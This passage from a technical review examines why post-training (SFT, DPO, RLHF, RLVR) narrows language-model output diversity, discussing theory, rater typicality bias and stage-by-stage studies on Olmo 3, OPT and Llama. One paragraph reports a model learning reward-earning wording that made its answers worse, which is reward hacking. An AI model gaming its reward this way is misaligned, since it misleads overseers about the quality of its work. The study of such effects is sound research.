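If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero whatever the value of β, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This is usually the case for correct answers in RLVR, where each one gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 2%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Once training has removed the wrong answers, the two correct ones have probabilities of about 94% and 6%. The rarer answer is now three times as likely as before, but the other is still 15 times as likely as it is, and lowering β further would not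 change that ratio.

When several answers have equal reward, the objective concentrates probability on one of them only if the reference model already did. Ten equally rewarded jokes that the reference model produced equally often would remain equally likely at the optimum. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong a description of what happens to tied answers.

The same correction applies to an example from Slocum and colleagues, who suggest that if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would still pick one nearly all the time. With an exact 50/50 split, training doesn't change the relative odds of the two words. With a 52/48 split and a reference model that uses both words equally often, the favoured word reaches 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01. Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives every text its own score, so in practice their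 point holds when β is small.

### What happens during training

The formula describes a perfectly trained model. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the updates along the way can favor one answer over another even when the formula treats them the same.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple case in which a model chooses among a fixed set of answers and training adjusts a separate score for each. The aim is to maximise the average reward, with no KL penalty. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and $a_i$ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then

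$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The push on each answer is its advantage (its reward minus the average reward) multiplied by its probability, because more probable answers are sampled more often. Suppose X and Y are equally good, with a reward of 1, and start at 30% and 20%. A bad answer with a reward of 0 has the other 50%. X and Y both have an advantage of 0.5, but the push is 0.15 on X and only 0.10 on Y. When the bad answer has fallen to 10%, X is at 62% and Y at 28%. When it has fallen to 1%, X is at 82% and Y at 17%. X has gone from 1.5 times as likely as Y to almost 5 times as likely, although both have the same reward.

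Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call this collapse inevitable and state that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty. If every answer has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so tied answers drift apart only while there are worse ones to displace. The drift also slows as the bad answer disappears. The equation leaves out the effect of a KL penalty, which pulls X and Y back towards their ratio in the reference model. When β is small, this pull is weak, and an ordinary training run may end before the ratio is restored. In a real language model, different answers also share parameters, so an update for one changes others in ways that this simple case does not capture.

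Sinha and colleagues' experiment on an artificial grid with four equally good regions fits the mechanism. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average of its group. The trained model ended up mostly in one region, even with a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, which cancels the multiplier, the model covered all four.

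GX-Chen and colleagues found something similar in a language model when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest on 2. The optimum can't explain that split, because at the optimum every run would have the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the starting model. Chance events early in training, amplified as Sinha and colleagues describe, more likely caused it. The reward came from an automatic check, so the experiment is about reinforcement learning in general, not human preferences.

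The narrowing was much milder when the same paper used a reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real conversations and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. The standard errors were about 0.25, so this is no clear change. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while diversity of wording rose. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can therefore leave a model far from the near-certainty shown in the table above.

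Many researchers instead attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF minimises the divergence of the model from the target, known as reverse KL. This penalises the model heavily for giving answers that the target makes very unlikely, but only lightly for leaving out some of the target's good answers. If the target has two peaks and the model is too simple to match both, it tends to cover only one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues on these grounds that methods based on reverse KL are prone to collapse, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of divergence as a neglected factor in RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible model can match both peaks with either direction of KL, so the shape of the target matters more. They also show that reversing the penalty does not guarantee variety, because the new objective has a different optimum, which can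 be just as concentrated.

This reply assumes that the model can reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't. Suppose training can reach only two models. One gives varied answers, is right 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. The other repeats a few safe answers, is always right and has a KL divergence of 5. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the varied model scores $0.98 - \beta$ and the repetitive one $1 - 5\beta$, so the repetitive model scores higher when β is below 0.005. A varied model that was always right might score higher than both, but training can't reach it. The argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and it is unclear how closely large language models can match such targets.

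### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the raters' preferences have been taken as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for a prompt that draws out more varied answers, trace part of the problem to the preferences themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this typicality bias, the reward has two parts:

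$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, and the base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Even at the optimum, typicality now widens the gap in probability between equally good answers, always in favour of the one that was already more common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers that started at 75% and 25% end up at 90% and 10%.

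To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. When an answer's relative typicality was one standard deviation higher, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47%. Analyzing all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for differences in correctness, gave slightly lower estimates of α, between 0.46 and 0.49.

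The association is clear, but its interpretation is less so. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness and organisation. A base model probably assigns higher probability to well-written text, and raters have good reason to find such text more helpful, so some of the measured α may reflect real differences in quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports a second check, using five base models and four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The problem with the first check is worse here because this comparison did not control for correctness. In addition, GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

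The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain. The study estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, which makes the exponent about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01. If α were also 0.57 for 20-token answers, the exponents would be 1.29 and 3.9. By these estimates, typicality bias could strongly narrow short outputs such as jokes and names when β is small, but would only mildly narrow long answers at β = 0.1. The evidence that raters have this bias is stronger than the evidence that it plays the "central role" in mode collapse that Zhang, Yu and colleagues claim.

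A more accurate reward model would still narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that a perfect estimate of what raters prefer includes their preference for conventional text.

### One reward for people who disagree

RLHF normally pools the choices of all raters into a single reward. A 60/40 split could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. It could also mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that A is better and many raters made mistakes. The reward model fits the same reward gap of 0.405 in all three cases, so the optimum is also the same.

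Whether that optimum is good depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If the disagreement is noise, exaggerating the majority preference works like a vote and makes the model better than any single rater.

If people really disagree, the same process suppresses minority views. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reward of each option is the logarithm of its share and the reference model gives each option equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Users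 who prefer another option get the same recommendation if they ask the question neutrally.

This mechanism can produce the default collapse that Dierking and colleagues describe, but it doesn't imply that the model loses in-context steerability, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. When a user says in the prompt that they are vegan, raters from both camps may well agree on a vegan recipe, and the optimum then favors that recipe.

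### What the theory predicts for different tasks

On questions of fact, informed raters should agree almost unanimously, so the model should converge on one answer, and most of the variance it loses is error. But the formula depends on what raters prefer, not on what is true. If 60% of raters favour a popular misconception over the correct answer, a reference model that gives each answer half the time would, after training at β = 0.1, repeat the misconception 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also expect such a model to be poorly calibrated, because it puts a very high probability on its chosen answer whether or not it is right.

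Refusals should follow the same pattern when a request is plainly dangerous. If 95% of raters prefer a refusal and the reference model refuses half the time, the optimal model at β = 0.1 has less than a one in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer. A deployed model that complies once in a hundred attempts is far from that optimum, perhaps because the training prompts did not resemble the request. On borderline requests, where raters disagree, the theory predicts a sharp switch between answering and refusing at the point where the majority's preference changes, with little variation on either side.

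Creative writing is different because many answers are about equally good. Small and irrelevant differences in reward, typicality bias and chance events in training determine which ones the model keeps producing, so the narrowing is largely arbitrary. In Slocum and colleagues' sample of two-sentence stories, a model trained with DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raters are unlikely to have wanted this, though the paper doesn't trace the name to the preference data.

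In reasoning tasks, the risk is that a model converges on one method. Slocum and colleagues give the example of geometry problems for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If a new problem can only be solved with coordinates, a model that matched the 60/40 split would almost certainly try them at least once in 16 attempts. For a model at the optimum for β = 0.1, whose reference model uses both methods equally often, the chance is 24%. If such a problem appeared in training, RLVR would reward only the coordinate solutions. When both methods work, however, RLVR rewards them equally, which at best preserves the reference model's ratio between them.

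## Which training stage removes the variance, and is the loss equal across tasks?

In open models measured after each training stage, SFT usually removes more variance than any later stage, although a later stage can remove more depending on the training data and model size. RLHF in the strict sense also narrows outputs, but its measured effect ranges from nearly total to barely noticeable. The loss varies widely across tasks. One finished Olmo 3 model kept 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning on geometry problems, but only 20% on one-sentence news summaries.

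### The early dispute

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. janus sampled OpenAI's instruct model text-davinci-002 and found that it answered open questions in nearly the same way every time, while the base model's answers varied. janus attributed this to RLHF, but later added a correction that OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on this model. OpenAI had instead used SFT on human-written answers and on model outputs that human raters had scored highly.

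A reply on the same forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), disputed that RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. By then the term covered two different claims. One, measured by per-input diversity, is that a model repeats itself when it gets the same prompt again. The other, measured by cross-input diversity, is that the model drifts towards one style of text whatever the prompt. Kirk and colleagues attribute this second claim to janus.

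### PPO against SFT on the same task

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled test of both claims. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce the SFT model, and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They then trained the SFT model against the reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF), with β at 0.05. The third condition, best-of-16, used the same reward model without reinforcement learning. They drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward.

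The 16 summaries that each model wrote of a post were much less diverse after PPO than after SFT, in both wording and meaning. The researchers repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, and found the same pattern in all five. The table gives results for the smallest and the largest.

| Diversity | OPT 125M, SFT | OPT 125M, RLHF | OPT 6.7B, SFT | OPT 6.7B, RLHF |
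|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, wording | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input, meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Cross-input, wording | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cross-input, meaning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 for wording, because only one n-gram in sixteen would be new. The largest OPT model scored 0.07, so it was giving almost the same summary every time, even at a temperature of 1.

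The evidence that RLHF also reduces diversity across inputs is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous demonstration of this kind of collapse, but the drop was small for LLaMA 7B and disappeared at the largest OPT size. The RLHF models wrote similar summaries each time they were given the same post, but they still wrote different summaries of different posts, as a good summariser should.

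Best-of-16 had about the same cross-input diversity as SFT, or slightly more. This suggests that the reward model's scoring alone doesn't explain the drop, and that reinforcement learning contributes to it. The comparison isn't quite even, because keeping the best of 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, while PPO has no such limit. The paper also doesn't report best-of-16's per-input diversity, the measure on which PPO made the big difference.

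Kirk and colleagues tried four values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger values gave less per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. This conflicts with the theory, in which a larger β usually preserves more variety. They offer no explanation, but the runs probably ended some distance from the theoretical optimum. If so, the formula for that optimum is not a reliable way to predict the result of a particular PPO run.

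The diversity findings also cover only summarisation. In early tests on instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their metrics suit short outputs and that the longer answers of RLHF models confound the comparison. Even if they are right, the paper can't support a general claim about chat assistants.

RLHF reduced variety but gave better answers on unfamiliar inputs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the SFT model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. RLHF's advantage in instruction following was clearest on requests with several linked steps, the test furthest from the training data. The news result depends heavily on the judge. In a check of 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, whereas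 human labellers preferred each model's summary 30% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base models, so their experiment shows the effect of PPO relative to SFT but not how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Later researchers attributed the loss of variance to different training stages: the reward step in creative tasks (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024), DPO in story generation (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) and SFT in reasoning (Dang and colleagues, 2025). Karouzos and colleagues, who summarise the three studies this way, object that none of them examined the effect of the training data separately from the training method.

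The study used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model. Three come from the reasoning line and three from the direct line, and both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Another six went straight from the base model to RLVR. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, and what percentage was left at the end.

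| Task | Reasoning: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept | Direct: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept | RLVR only: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | −53 | −2 | +1 | 46 | −24 | −19 | +1 | 59 | 93 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26 | 71 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23 | 105 |
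| Writing programs (MBPP) | −72 | +1 | +1 | 31 | −62 | −13 | −2 | 24 | 94 |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | 38 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26 | 103 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | +1 | 43 | −10 | −42 | −9 | 39 | 95 |
| Geometry (MATH) | −46 | +3 | +4 | 62 | −9 | −42 | +2 | 51 | 92 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21 | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 | 99 |
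| Format instructions (IFEval) | −45 | −7 | +9 | 56 | −51 | −5 | 0 | 44 | 92 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | 46 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35 | 76 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 | 95 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | 52 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 | 89 |
| **Mean of all 15 tasks** | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |

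SFT caused the largest average loss in both lines, but in the direct line the pattern varied by task. On stories, contested topics and programming, SFT caused most of the loss and DPO added little. On news summaries, algebra, geometry and TruthfulQA, SFT left much of the variety, which DPO then removed. Unusually, in school mathematics DPO raised diversity by 21 points and RLVR lowered it by 37.

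Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small DPO loss in the reasoning line to SFT having left little to remove, but this is only a partial explanation. DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with 37% in the direct line. The direct line's DPO data differed too, with extra multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

The comparison of SFT stages is also complicated because the direct line started its SFT from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety. The direct line then trained on another 2.2 million examples from several GPT models, which restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first round of SFT had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of sources. That is plausible, since the reasoning line had learned from only two teacher models,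 but the new data also dropped the reasoning text and added other kinds of task. An experiment that changed only the number of teachers would show whether their explanation is right.

More variety is not always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can also be too diverse. One of the RLVR-only Olmo 3 models, which was rewarded for following format instructions, was twice as diverse as the base model when predicting the output of programs (0.49 against 0.24), with no visible benefit. It solved 59% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 61% for the base model.

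### Why reinforcement learning alone preserved so much

The models that skipped SFT and DPO kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, partly because they changed so little. On GSM8K, they got between 50% and 61% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished direct model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

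A later version with RLVR on code is the exception. It raised the share of correct HumanEval programs from 1.6% to 66.5% without reducing overall diversity. But its correct programs were less diverse than the base model's (0.07 against 0.12), so the overall diversity came largely from incorrect programs.

The loss of diversity also depended on the type of reward. On average, training on format instructions preserved 99% of diversity and training on code preserved 88%, with mathematics in between. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards narrow the outputs more. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested only one or two models per type of reward.

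None of this is evidence about RLHF, because the final stage in all three lines is RLVR. That stage also ran without a KL penalty. The paper suggests that dropping the penalty lets a model recover kinds of answer that earlier stages suppressed. The reasoning line's 4-point gain fits that explanation, but the direct line lost another 5 points after the same kind of RLVR stage.

### Which tasks lose most?

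The ranking does not divide simply into creative and factual tasks. Stories kept 37% of their variance in both lines, close to the average. Contested topics kept 22%, less than any mathematics task, and one-sentence news summaries kept the least in both lines.

The tasks also started with very different amounts of variety, which percentages don't show. By the Vendi score, the base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 different stories in 16 attempts, and both finished models wrote 2.6. On contested topics the score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. On GSM8K it fell only from 2.1 to 1.3 for the reasoning model and 1.5 for the direct model, because there was little variety to lose. The finished models therefore still vary more on stories than on math problems.

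On contested topics, the size of the loss depends on how diversity is measured. Diversity of meaning fell by 78% in both lines, while logical diversity fell much less, from 1.09 to 1.04 in the reasoning line and to 0.95 in the direct line. The answers became similar in content and phrasing but still contradicted each other about as often as they agreed.

Sampling temperature does not explain these losses. Moving the base model from its recommended settings to the study's temperature of 0.6 lowered its diversity of meaning by only 11% on average, while the reasoning line lost 62% during SFT.

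### Errors removed and ideas lost

Karouzos and colleagues used quality-filtered diversity to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors on six tasks with checkable answers. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey rules such as a word limit, and 57% to 64% in mathematics.

The results for code are less clear. On HumanEval, the paper attributes less than 10% of the lost variety to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors. But only 1.6% of the base model's attempts were correct, so the estimate of variety among its correct answers comes from few problems. On MBPP, the paper attributes 38% of the loss to narrowing, but the averages in its appendix imply 62% to 65%. The paper may have swapped the shares for narrowing and error removal.

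A separate measure of how much correct programs differ in structure supports the higher figure for MBPP. Structural diversity on MBPP fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the reasoning model and 0.69 in the direct model. On HumanEval it barely changed: it was 0.59 in the base model, 0.53 in the reasoning model and 0.59 in the direct model. Although both benchmarks consist of short Python tasks, post-training removed a good deal of real variety on MBPP, while the variety it removed on HumanEval was mostly errors.

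Real narrowing reduces the gain from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56% to 80% and the reasoning model's by only 0.4 points, but the reasoning model was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Algebra gives a better comparison, between two models that each got about 49% right. Voting added 15 points for the model with twice the diversity among its correct answers and 7 points for the other.

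Voting lowered scores on TruthfulQA, where the most common answer is often the misconception that the question tends to elicit. The base model's score fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, while the finished direct model's barely changed, from 8.1% to 8.0%. The misconceptions were therefore already the most common answers before post-training, although Karouzos and colleagues say that collapse amplifies such errors.

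### Switching off the reasoning text

The reasoning model might give similar answers because it works through each problem at length first, rather than because of what it learned in training. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each answer with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. They measured only the final answers, both with and without reasoning.

Removing the reasoning did not restore diversity on most tasks. Diversity on GSM8K was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, and on contested topics it rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. The narrowing on these tasks must therefore come from the trained weights. Removing the reasoning also lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

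The paper's table shows variety recovering on summaries, although its text says variety recovered on no task. Diversity on Reddit summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also more than doubled on CNN/DailyMail and nearly doubled on XSum. But the summaries became worse. On Reddit posts, the share that the judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the recovered variety was probably just poor summarising.

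### The view from single tokens

Yang and colleagues also found that in the Llama families, post-training affected the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each token, more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The instruct models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models.

Post-training is not the main reason the branching factor falls during an answer. In both base and instruct models, replacing the first part of an answer with random tokens made the branching factor jump, and it then declined again as the model continued its own text. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

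Lower variance makes scores less sensitive to sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.0% under cautious settings and 63.5% when the researchers sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1. The instruct version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Small models are less stable. The 8B instruct model dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%, a bigger loss than the "typically < 10%" in Yang and colleagues' summary.

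They also looked at the stages separately, using story prompts and the older OLMo 2 models. In the 7B model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Which stage matters more can therefore differ between two sizes of the same model family.

SFT can strongly narrow a model's outputs without any preference data. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning Llama on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning on Llama itself. The distilled model's branching factor on science questions was 1.23, compared with 1.31 for Meta's instruct model and 1.35 for the base model. Distilled models write longer answers, which lowers their average branching factor, but it was still lower than that of Llama 3 instruct models when Yang and colleagues cut the answers to the same length.

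### How much belongs to RLHF proper?

The RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects released checkpoints from an open pipeline after SFT, DPO and PPO, which allow the most direct comparison of all the stages. On story prompts, Yang and colleagues found that SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. PPO and DPO, each starting from the same SFT model, lowered it further to 2.17, which is about a tenth of the total fall.

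Even a reduction of about a tenth in the effective number of choices per token can matter, because it compounds. Over 100 tokens, a drop from 2.35 to 2.17 divides the effective number of continuations by about 2,900, though many of the lost continuations may have differed only in phrasing.

Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, narrowed the model's outputs less. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh samples expose the model to neglected answers, whereas DPO and PPO train "offline" on a fixed dataset. But PPO also trains on fresh samples from the current model, so this can't fully explain the difference.

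At a larger scale, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and saw the entropy of the responses fall continuously. This happened during the reinforcement-learning stage, so SFT can't be responsible for it. Human preferences may not be the only cause, because the reward combined a preference-based model with automatic checks on mathematics and code.

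Part of that fall may reflect flaws in the reward. In Shen and colleagues' first run, test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined, as the model learned wording that earned high rewards without making its answers better. The model's answers scored above reference answers on about 90% of newly collected prompts, but when the researchers read them, many were worse. A model that puts the same rewarded pattern into every answer becomes less varied and less useful. Shen and colleagues instead link the rapid loss of diversity to the model learning coarse differences between answers and missing finer ones. They responded by choosing harder prompts and training on mathematics and code first.

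These results are hard to compare directly. PPO left OPT 6.7B with almost no variety in its summaries, reduced variety slightly further in the RLHFlow pipeline, and made no clear difference to the number of distinct answers in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. Differences in the earlier SFT stage may explain some of the contrast. Kirk and colleagues' SFT models had learned from summaries by many different Reddit users and their outputs still varied a great deal, so PPO had a lot of variety to remove. Modern SFT data often comes from a few other language models, and much of the variety is gone before preference training begins. The measures, tasks and values of β also differ between the experiments, so this explanation remains untested.

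RLHF itself therefore accounts for a large loss of per-input variety in summarisation and a modest further loss in stories. The differences between the 15 Olmo 3 tasks come from a pipeline of SFT, DPO and RLVR. None of these studies compared mathematics, factual questions and refusals just before and just after reinforcement learning on human preferences, so it is unknown whether that stage would produce the same ranking of tasks.

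## What happens to creative and open-ended writing?

Post-training tends to make a model's stories more alike in plot, theme, emotion and style, even when the wording becomes more varied, as it did in the Olmo 3 reasoning model. An early study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), found that the chat versions of Llama 2 had lower token entropy than the base versions and gave answers that fell into distinct clusters. Because it compared base and chat models, it measured the effect of all post-training, not RLHF alone.

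### One story or a hundred

Someone who asks for a bedtime story wants one good story and never sees what the model wrote for other people. A teacher who reads thirty pupils' stories, or a developer who generates ten thousand for training data, sees the whole collection. The same change can improve each story but make the collection worse. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser found that writing with AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other.

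In preference training, raters and the reward model evaluate each story separately, so repetition across stories, such as fifty in a row about a lighthouse keeper, doesn't affect the scores. Training can therefore improve every story while making the collection less varied, even if all the raters judge well.

This is also why most readers would probably prefer the finished model's story to the base model's. The finished model was trained to produce what raters like, while a base model often goes off topic or stops making sense. For this reason, Shypula and colleagues argue that diversity has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use, though their evidence for preference tuning was weaker for stories than for code.

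### Emotion, theme and style

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked the changes across the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops (Tell Me a Story), and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions each write five continuations. The original endings served as the human comparison.

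To measure theme, they turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated the distance $\Delta_t$ from each sentence to the next. The score is

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the }\Delta_t}{\text{mean of the }\Delta_t}$$

A story that lingers on a scene and then jumps ten years scores higher than one that moves forward in equal steps. A classifier labelled the emotion in every sentence, and a second embedding model represented each text's style, largely separately from its content. The theme and emotion scores describe what happens within a story, whereas the two style scores in the table compare stories with each other.

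| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme (CV) | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
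| Style variance among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

SFT and DPO caused nearly all of the change. RLVR added little and made the style slightly more varied. As with the smaller Olmo 3 models, none of these steps was RLHF in the strict sense. The last row is the best evidence on output variance, because it compares a model's answers to the same prompt with each other. The fall from 0.83 to 0.37 between the SFT and DPO versions is the best-controlled comparison, because both received identical instructions and wrote continuations of similar length.

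The finished model moved through its themes slightly faster than the human writers, with an average step from one sentence to the next of 1.167 against 1.133, but its steps varied less in size. Shuffling the sentences within each continuation lowered the unevenness score by 0.023 for the human writers and by only 0.005 for the finished model, so the writers' unevenness depended more on the order they chose for their sentences.

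Although instructed to keep the tone, style and voice of the opening, the model wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the opening came from. On a measure of distance between style distributions, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the finished model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart. The share of sentences showing conflict or surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between the human collections and by 3.3 points between the model's continuations.

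### How much of the base model's range was worth keeping?

The base model's style varied six times as much as that of the *New Yorker* writers, but this isn't evidence of literary skill. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the writers and 15 for the finished model, so much of the text probably lacked normal punctuation. Li and colleagues also sampled at a fairly high temperature, 1.2.

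The difference in prompts alone could account for most of the apparent loss. The base model had received only the opening of each story, while the other versions also received instructions to continue it. In a control experiment, the researchers added these instructions to the base model's prompt, and its style variance on *New Yorker* stories dropped from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The finished model scored 0.37. (The researchers recalculated the scores for this test, so they differ from those in the table.)

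Training still had an effect beyond that of the instructions. In the other two collections, the base model's style variance was already near the human level and the instructions hardly changed it, while the finished model's fell to 0.52 and 0.33 times the human level. The instructions made the base model slightly more uneven in theme, and so closer to the human writers, while the finished model was less uneven in all three collections. West and Potts found that base models did better than their post-trained versions at creative writing, which suggests that some of the extra range is useful.

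The results for emotion depend heavily on the model family. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and instruct versions of three other models. The table gives the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity. The human figures vary between comparisons because the researchers recalculated them for the stories available in each one.

| Model | *New Yorker*: human / base / finished | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
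|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 41.0 / 79.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 19.5 | 23.2 / 33.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0 / 67.6 / 38.9 | 25.4 / 43.8 / 29.1 | 22.6 / 30.0 / 28.6 |
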